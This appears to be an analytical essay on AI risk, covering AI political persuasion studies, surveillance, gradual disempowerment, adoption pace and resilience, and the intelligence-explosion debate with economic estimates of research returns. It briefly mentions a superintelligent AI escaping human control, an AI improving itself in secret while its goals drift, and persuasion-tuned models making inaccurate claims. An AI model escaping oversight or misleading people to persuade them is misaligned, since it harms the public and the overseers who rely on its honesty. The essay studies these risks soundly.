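In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether political persuasion requires the best AI. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no such conversation.

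Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Ten times as much computing power in the original training added about 1.6 points to the shift in opinion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size but tuned differently, differed by 3.5 points, more than the roughly 3.2 points that a hundred times as much computing power would add.

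Hackenburg and colleagues also made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, more persuasive. At each turn of the conversation, it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the shift in opinion from about 6 points to 9, as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o achieved. A group that can't afford to train a leading model might therefore get similar results.

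However, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o, trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people, to choose the small model's replies. The experiment shows that a small model can be very persuasive when a more capable model chooses its replies, but not that a model running on a laptop is enough by itself.

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27 per cent better than telling the model to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62 per cent of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, tuning and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, since telling a model to invent information did not make it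 more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

### From a conversation to an election

The people in these experiments were paid volunteers. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, and 2 per cent of them have a conversation that shifts their opinion by 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one follow-up, in which about 40 per cent of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, the average shift across the million voters would be 0.08 points on a 100-point scale after a month. The other side can use the same software, which would cancel some of that shift.

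*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. It cites other work finding that AI can persuade people to take political action, and an NPR report from July that AI could make campaigns' text messages more effective. But it also cites 59 randomised experiments in which political advertising had small effects, whatever the message or audience. A campaign's main difficulty is still getting undecided voters to spend nine minutes arguing with a machine. If people start asking their everyday chatbots for political advice, whoever controls those chatbots would no longer face that difficulty.

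### When a government saves the money

Carlini's cost argument applies to governments as well as criminals, and the harm governments could do is closer to catastrophe. Suppose a state wants to listen to half an hour of telephone calls a day from each of a million people. It needs 62,500 people listening for eight hours a day. If software transcribes the calls and passes on one in 1,000, about 63 people are enough. The software would miss things and wrongly flag innocent people, but Carlini doubts that those in power would care very much.

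The 62,500 listeners would also have been a safeguard, because any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Carlini, who admits to being no expert on politics, suggests that an autocrat today may have to keep something like 10 or 20 per cent of the population content, and that AI could reduce this to a tiny fraction. But a few dozen loyal officials can't arrest everyone the software flags. Watching people requires only modest AI, while replacing the police and soldiers who act on the results would require capable robots.

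### Harms that pile up until something breaks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes sudden catastrophes from slow ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent machine escaping human control after an intelligence explosion. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

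Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

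Average AI could do much of the early damage in her scenario. It can already produce propaganda and watch people, and errors shared across systems could cause failures in different places at the same time. But eliminating 40 per cent of jobs would take AI that does most of those jobs well. Running AI systems without human maintenance, as the scenario assumes, would also take AI that capable, and the attack on power grids on three continents requires more than average skill. The general hypothesis requires less than her example, because the trigger could be something else, such as a pandemic or an ordinary financial crisis.

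Damage must also build up faster than people repair it. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage to a society every year, and the society repairs 10 per cent of the total each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, however long this continues, so a society that breaks down only at 80 units is safe. But if the damage weakens its courts, newspapers and schools so much that it repairs only 5 per cent a year, the total climbs towards 100 and passes 80 after about 18 years. The hypothesis therefore depends more on whether AI's harms impair a society's ability to recover than on how many there are. Kasirzadeh describes plausible ways this could happen but gives no measurements, and she leaves open where the breaking point lies.

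She replies to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She argues that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread, but weaker evidence that they become permanent, since the world largely recovered from it.

### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

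*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe with no attack or triggering event. It begins with the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, but don't do so automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. A government that depends on its citizens as taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them completely, while governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive.

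Kulveit and colleagues then argue that if these systems stop needing human work and thought, they may drift away from what people want. Their argument requires machines to be "more competitive" than people, but not necessarily better. They point out that AI-made stories and pictures already spread because they are cheap and easy to personalise, even though the best human artists do better work. A call-centre program that saves an employer 3 per cent is competitive in the same sense.

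But wages and other pay for work have made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for more than a century. Automating call centres hardly changes how much companies and governments need people. Average AI would not be enough to greatly reduce that need, because AI would have to do nearly every job well enough, including any new ones that displaced workers turned to. It might not have to be brilliant at any of them, but wherever it was unreliable, someone would still have to check and correct it.

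Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may be more effective than people at acting on the harmful incentives institutions already have. For instance, a company that profits from keeping users on its app could have AI test millions of ways to keep them there. Average AI can contribute through volume, but finding weaknesses in users that no marketing department has found takes more capable AI.

They also argue that these systems can make each other worse. Suppose people lose their wages and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. They have an income, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying. This premise is about how institutions affect each other, so it doesn't assume any particular level of AI capability.

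People could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events. They might stay rich but decide very little or, in the severe version, struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This could happen without anyone intending it, as each company or country replaces people with AI to keep up with its rivals. But AI would have to run most of the economy and the state with little human help, which is far beyond what average AI can do.

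### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both accounts include the processes that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow them. Societies notice the harm, and people who lose jobs or rights form movements, go on strike and change governments. In the repair example above, such resistance would raise the rate of repair as the damage becomes visible.

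The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They say people might try to protect their jobs through politics, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics too. This explains why resistance might fail, but not why it would fail in every country when their politics are so different.

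Resistance doesn't guarantee safety either. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. That danger wouldn't depend on how good AI actually is.

### The case for slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing better AI from turning it into products, which is slower, and reorganising companies around those products, which is slower still. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American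 adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try AI on less important work before trusting it with decisions that matter. They take seriously the harms Kasirzadeh describes, including inequality, surveillance and the loss of social trust, but think these are unlikely to become existential. They note that her account still relies heavily on attackers. They leave military AI out of their analysis, while Kasirzadeh treats it as one of three systems through which a crisis could spread.

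They recommend countering misuse by defending the places where attacks arrive. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they put more trust in spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. The software described earlier spends $50 for each successful fraud. If a filter stopped 99 of every 100 messages, each success would cost $5,000, more than the human fraudster spent on each one. But Carlini estimates that models became 100 times cheaper in three years. If that happened again, the cost would fall back to $50 unless the filter also improved.

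### The pace of adoption in 2026

The American job market has so far changed about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the journalist Derek Thompson agrees, though he rejects their views on safety. Unemployment was below 5 per cent and economic growth was average. Meng and Chen give two figures for the time AI saves workers, and even the higher one is less than an hour in a 40-hour week.

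Elsewhere, adoption has been much faster. At the software company that ordered its developers to double their output, AI went from reviewing a minority of code changes to reviewing most of them in little more than a year. Meta let its customer service AI transfer control of accounts before the AI could reliably resist scammers. That is hard to reconcile with the expectation that companies will wait until AI has proved reliable before giving it important powers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are watching, as in hospitals and power stations, and that Meta's customer service is not such a case.

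The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI just another technology. A slow start is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Factories were also slow to electrify, but they eventually replaced their steam engines.

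Slow adoption protects workers, but it can make misuse worse. In the follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI. A criminal can adopt a new model the day it comes out, while a school or a small hospital may take years to adopt the defences against it.

### What resilience can and can't do

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with a small model support this point, because limits on the largest models would not stop a patient group from tuning a smaller one. Even a few months'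 delay could still help if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

Resilience can reduce losses quickly. Since 2024 the FBI has been contacting victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud while scammers are still taking their money. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has notified more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 per victim. This works whether or not the scammer used AI. The saving is an estimate because no one knows how much the victims would otherwise have lost.

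*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, also argues for making resilience central to national AI strategy. Building resilience is difficult because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, schools, hospitals and companies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. Their argument therefore gives better reasons to build resilience than to expect that societies will adapt.

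Most of these defences also do nothing about gradual disempowerment. A spam filter, for example, can't make an employer or a government need people. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. Workers' share of income can fall for other reasons, such as weaker unions, so no single measure would be enough to show that disempowerment was happening. But if AI were replacing human work across the economy, that 60 per cent share should be one of the first figures to fall.

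## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, would mainly require AI that is good at one job, designing better AI, whereas gradual disempowerment would require AI that can do nearly every job.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good opened the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultra-intelligent machine" early. In the passages that organism.earth quotes, Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. The argument that an explosion would follow is only a few lines long:

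1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs further assumptions. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design one better than itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good only implied that this process repeats, with the second machine designing a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Even endless repetition need not produce an explosion, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Good's argument therefore also needs the premise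 that each improvement makes the next at least proportionally easier, so that a designer that is 10 per cent better can produce a successor that is at least 10 per cent better again.

Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. The table shows the scores of later generations if the improvement stays at 10 per cent, and if that percentage halves with each generation.

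| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, every machine is better than its designer, as Good's argument requires, yet none ever reaches 122. The AI researcher Toby Walsh also points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times and still stay below a fixed limit.

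A teacher in Berkeley exposed the same gap by replacing machine design with teaching in Good's argument. A "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers could train even better teachers, so there would be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching. The philosopher David Chalmers, who reported this parody after hearing it, thinks AI design may differ from teaching in this respect. Good's argument needs that difference, but his four steps don't establish it.

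### Chalmers makes the step explicit

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument around three levels. He defined AI as at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ as more intelligent than any person, and AI++ as being as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argued that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of that. He made each prediction conditional on nothing preventing it, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

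The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people make the first AI by a method they can extend. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily extend that method to produce something cleverer. Developers can probably extend machine learning, since they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

Chalmers stated the premise missing from Good's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++. He named it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, each generation can design a successor that improves on it by at least the same proportion as it improved on its own designer, and intelligence eventually passes any given level. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because at 10 per cent a generation, intelligence increases a hundredfold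 within 49 generations.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases approaches a limit. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that the argument rules out shrinking increases by definition, since each generation must beat the last by a fixed minimum. This is correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would meet the definition.

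Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. His main example is Alan Turing, who he says was only modestly better at design than the average person, but who helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also isn't clear that Turing's advantage in design was small. Chalmers seems to have known that the thesis was the weak point. In his reply to the commentaries, he says the whole case may depend largely on it and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

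Steady 10 per cent gains produce an explosion only if the generations are short. A tenfold improvement takes about 25 generations, which is 50 years at one every two years and about two years at one a month. Chalmers therefore added that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain and so take less time over each step. In 1996 Yudkowsky had described the extreme case, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work and the workers are themselves programs running on those computers. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings well before then, and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends.

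### Seed AI and the returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's more lasting contribution was to change the starting point of Good's argument, which was a machine far better than any person. From about 2000, Yudkowsky wrote about "seed AI", a program that might be much less capable than a person overall but could understand and rewrite its own code. Each rewrite would make it better at the next one. Chalmers accepted that an explosion could in principle start below the human level, but wasn't convinced that such limited systems could keep improving themselves.

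Today, a language model helps write the training code and run the experiments that developers use to make its successor. This differs somewhat from what Yudkowsky described, because the model doesn't directly edit the billions of numbers it consists of. Ord counts both methods as recursive self-improvement, and the difference matters little to the argument as long as the successor is better at the same work.

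In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as one of investment. Thinking can go into making more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, and these produce more thinking. The key issue is the return on each round. Suppose an AI spends 100 days' worth of research on its own software, and the improvement gives it an extra 120 days' worth. Reinvesting those gives 144, then 173, and the total grows without limit. If the first 100 days give only 80, the next rounds give 64 and 51, and the total never passes 500. Although the gains shrink each round in the second case, they still multiply the original research by nearly five, which could matter a great deal if it happened quickly.

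Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curve of returns it believes in, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves. Possible evidence included human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs. Economists now do something similar when they estimate r, the returns to research effort.

### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson had already disputed Yudkowsky's picture in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an online exchange that began in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that suddenly improves itself.) Yudkowsky thought that one project might find the right design and quickly outgrow everybody else. Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from a great many small innovations, which different companies make and then sell to each other or copy, so a project that relied only on its own ideas would miss most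 improvements.

Suppose a company's own ideas account for a tenth of the progress in its AI, while suppliers, universities and rivals account for the rest. If AI makes the company's researchers ten times as productive, its progress becomes only 1.9 times as fast. For it to go much faster, the other nine-tenths would have to speed up too, and by then the whole economy would be speeding up. Hanson objects to the idea that one machine or one company would leave everyone else behind, but he doesn't rule out very fast growth across the whole economy.

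Hanson's later essay, which *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) quotes, gives a second reason. For one AI to improve explosively without its owners noticing that its goals had changed, a technology would have to advance in one big jump, improve a wide range of abilities and stay secret inside one project. Hanson considers each of these rare and puts the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent. Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that they are unrelated, however, and the second condition no longer looks so rare, because each new language model improves on its predecessor at coding, mathematics, translation and much else together.

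Developments since 2008 have favoured Hanson on one important point, because no company has a long lead and even downloadable models are not far behind. But Ord observes that faster progress would make the same lead more valuable. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Hanson also thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because intelligence was rising anyway. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy add to what people can do. Their disagreement here was again more about speed than direction. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, enough to take people to AI+ but nowhere near the gap between a mouse and a human.

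### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published an essay in 2017 called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". A copy at the Lifeboat Foundation is titled "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. He says that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do. On this view, a machine with a better "brain" would soon be held back by everything around it.

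Chollet's evidence, as Mind Matters (2018) quotes it, is that billions of human brains have existed and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all those people lived before there were computers and very few of the rest tried. No single person has designed and built an airliner either, but large companies do. If intelligence lies mostly in groups and their accumulated knowledge, as Chollet argues, then an AI company with thousands of people, a vast library and many copies of a model working together should be compared to a civilisation's research effort rather than a single brain.

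Chalmers had answered a similar objection from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen by saying that developers can supply the missing parts, for example by giving an AI a robot body or surrounding it with other intelligent systems. Language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, and an AI researcher's environment is mostly code, data and computers. This answers the point about culture fairly well, but it is a weaker answer for parts of the environment that change slowly, such as chip factories.

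Chollet makes his better argument in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it typically doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, develops this objection furthest. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but thinks the evidence is far too weak to support the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

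Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are gone. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Computer chips are the example closest to AI. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so the industry needed more people and money to keep up that pace. Thorstad uses this evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 case for an intelligence explosion assumed that computers had improved at a similar pace with roughly constant effort.

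The criticism of Bostrom is right, but the same figures are less damaging to the argument as a whole. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Better chips don't increase the number of human researchers. But if programs did the research, and a chip twice as powerful could run twice as many of them, each doubling would double the number of researchers, while the next would take only about 14 per cent more research. Real chip research also needs factories and tests, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find.

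Clancy, in *What if we could automate invention?*, gives a simple example of the same thing, in which progress speeds up if the number of inventors grows faster than the difficulty of inventing. Each step up in technology needs twice as many inventors as the last, but makes the economy large enough to build ten times as many robot inventors. Each step therefore takes a fifth as long as the one before, so a step that took a century is followed by one of 20 years and then one of four. If each step brought only 1.5 times as many robots, the next would take a third longer.

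The objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a process has ten equally long parts and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole is only ten times as fast. One slow part, perhaps a long training run or a delivery of chips, would stop the growth that Thorstad has in mind. But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which is enough for an intelligence explosion if that means compressing years of progress into months. *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 paper co-written by Tom Davidson, makes the related argument that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend.

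The objection from physical limits has much the same answer. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite in 2026. The actual population is about 8 billion. Growth was accelerating when the forecasters fitted their curve, but it later slowed. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. A curve can fit the early part of a process well and fail later, as the population curve did, so the important question is how far the process goes before the curve fails. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and that finite growth still changed the world.

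### If intelligence is not one quantity

Chalmers showed that Good's argument does not require a single scale of intelligence, although it seems to. Many researchers doubt that such a scale exists, since a system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging people. The argument instead requires an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming is a candidate. Increases in this ability must also bring increases in others that people care about, such as doing science or designing weapons.

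An explosion in programming ability might leave other abilities far behind, and we would have to observe machines to learn how closely these abilities are connected. Chalmers thought enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion matter. He also noted that a system that was superb at programming but lacked some other ability might still build another system that had it.

The choice of scale also weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. Thorstad doubts an intelligence explosion partly because exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But these ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers made the general point in 2010 that if the argument for an intelligence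 explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one. Measuring AI's effect on research, such as how much sooner a given improvement arrives, avoids much of this problem.

### A lower trigger

Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at everything, including poetry and law, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. Later writers dropped the other requirements. In *Rebooting the singularity*, rapid progress follows once AI can contribute to AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from "AI that can accelerate research" and argues that it could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

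A second change to the argument gets less attention. Good imagined a series of machines, each more intelligent than the last. Ord notes that recent economic models often assume instead an AI that does research about as well as a person and then needs less computing power, so that the same computers can run more copies of it. He calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, since no machine in it has to become more intelligent. The argument could therefore apply to AI that is merely good enough, if it is run in very large numbers.

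Both changes help explain why people came to think today's technology could set off an intelligence explosion. Language models aren't ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but AI has been contributing to AI research for years. Ord's examples include better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of these networks, in 2022. AI now writes code for new systems and runs experiments to improve them.

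Meeting the lower trigger is also weaker evidence that an explosion will follow. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything could replace every AI researcher, but one that merely contributes leaves people to do the rest. If AI makes 30 per cent of the work ten times as fast and the other 70 per cent takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by only 37 per cent. AI has been able to contribute for at least a decade, and no explosion has followed. Good's successors therefore have to show how much of the work AI can take over, and whether each gain makes a larger one possible.

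## The feedback loop in equations, with current estimates

Each gain makes a larger one possible only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists study this with a short equation and try to estimate its terms from the history of AI research.

### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. It doubles when, for example, a program can do the same work with half the compute. Let E stand for research effort, the combined work of human and AI researchers. Chan and colleagues write the speed of improvement as

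dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. The exponent λ shows how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of quality takes twice as long as the one before.

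When people do the research, progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Under full automation, more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Better software might instead make each AI researcher more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises research effort in the same proportion, though they admit the assumption is questionable.

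Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β),

where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1+λ−β. That number also passes 1 when λ passes β, but it usually has a different value.)

### What different values of r would mean

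In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When A doubles, ideas become harder to find, which alone would divide the growth rate by 2^1.01, or about 2.01. But research effort also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. Growth is therefore 1.31 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements reduce the compute needed for training. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, and so on. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

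If r is 0.7 instead, with the same β, the exponent λ is about 0.71. Doubling the effort then multiplies the growth rate by only 1.63, too little to offset the greater difficulty, so each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |
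| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| Total for nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 108 months |

Nine doublings improve the software 512-fold in every column, but they take less than a year and a half in one case and nine years in another.

If the doublings in the r = 1.39 column continued, an infinite number of them would fit into about 19 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation has to fail before then. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

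An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of rapid progress either. The table starts from today's pace and leaves out any sudden jump in research effort when AI takes over, although the AI workforce could be far larger than the human one. If effort rose tenfold overnight in the r = 0.7 case, progress would become about five times as fast, then slow with each doubling and return to today's pace after about eight of them. Those eight doublings would take 16 months, instead of 36 at today's pace.

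### Where the estimates of r come from

The values in Chan and colleagues' example are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). That paper estimates r for computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field. They measured software quality using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for the same performance had fallen.

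Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Doubling the research input eventually improves software 2.3-fold if r is 1.2 and 3.7-fold if r is 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals are very wide. The interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the other two run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71. At 0.38 the loop would quickly die out, and at 2.71 it would accelerate even faster than in Chan and colleagues' example.

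Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of language papers misses some of the research behind language models. For example, the models use a technique called residual connections, whose design owes much to work in computer vision. So they also measured inputs at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, inputs grew a little more than threefold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. That makes r about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out university research, which would probably raise r if included, because universities' staff and computing power have grown more slowly.

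The value λ = 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when it should make progress less than twice as fast because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope the ratio of λ to β is still about right, even though the data are too poor to estimate each exponent precisely.

The ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, and their difference determines how quickly. Halving both, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last instead of 76. A tenfold speed-up would then take 17 doublings and about 32 months. If the first doubling takes seven and a half months, which matches Ho and Whitfill's figure of threefold growth a year, the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years. That would still be a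 dramatic acceleration, but governments would have three times as long to respond as in the 17-month case.

Two further problems affect all these figures. The compute used in AI grew enormously over the years that supplied the data, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when developers use a lot of compute but small ones when they use little. Such dependence would make the true r lower if compute stopped growing. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting them would raise r.

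Applying the equation to AI also stretches it far beyond the conditions economists designed it for. Jones's model describes economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. With an infinite number of researchers, the model implies infinite progress almost at once, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition, r > 1, and finds that the returns may be high enough for software alone to produce this kind of growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

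### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The standard model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company with a million AI researchers but no more chips than before could have far more ideas than it could test. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how well research labour can replace research compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so researchers with little compute can make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens in a bakery. Extra cooks help for a while, but eventually the number of ovens limits how much bread the bakery can make.

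When σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, labour's share of research spending reduces the effect of adding AI researchers, so r times that share has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, which leaves a third for labour. Multiplying their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, by a third gives 0.4 to 0.63, well below the threshold. When σ is below 1, explosive growth requires new ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

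To estimate σ, they looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

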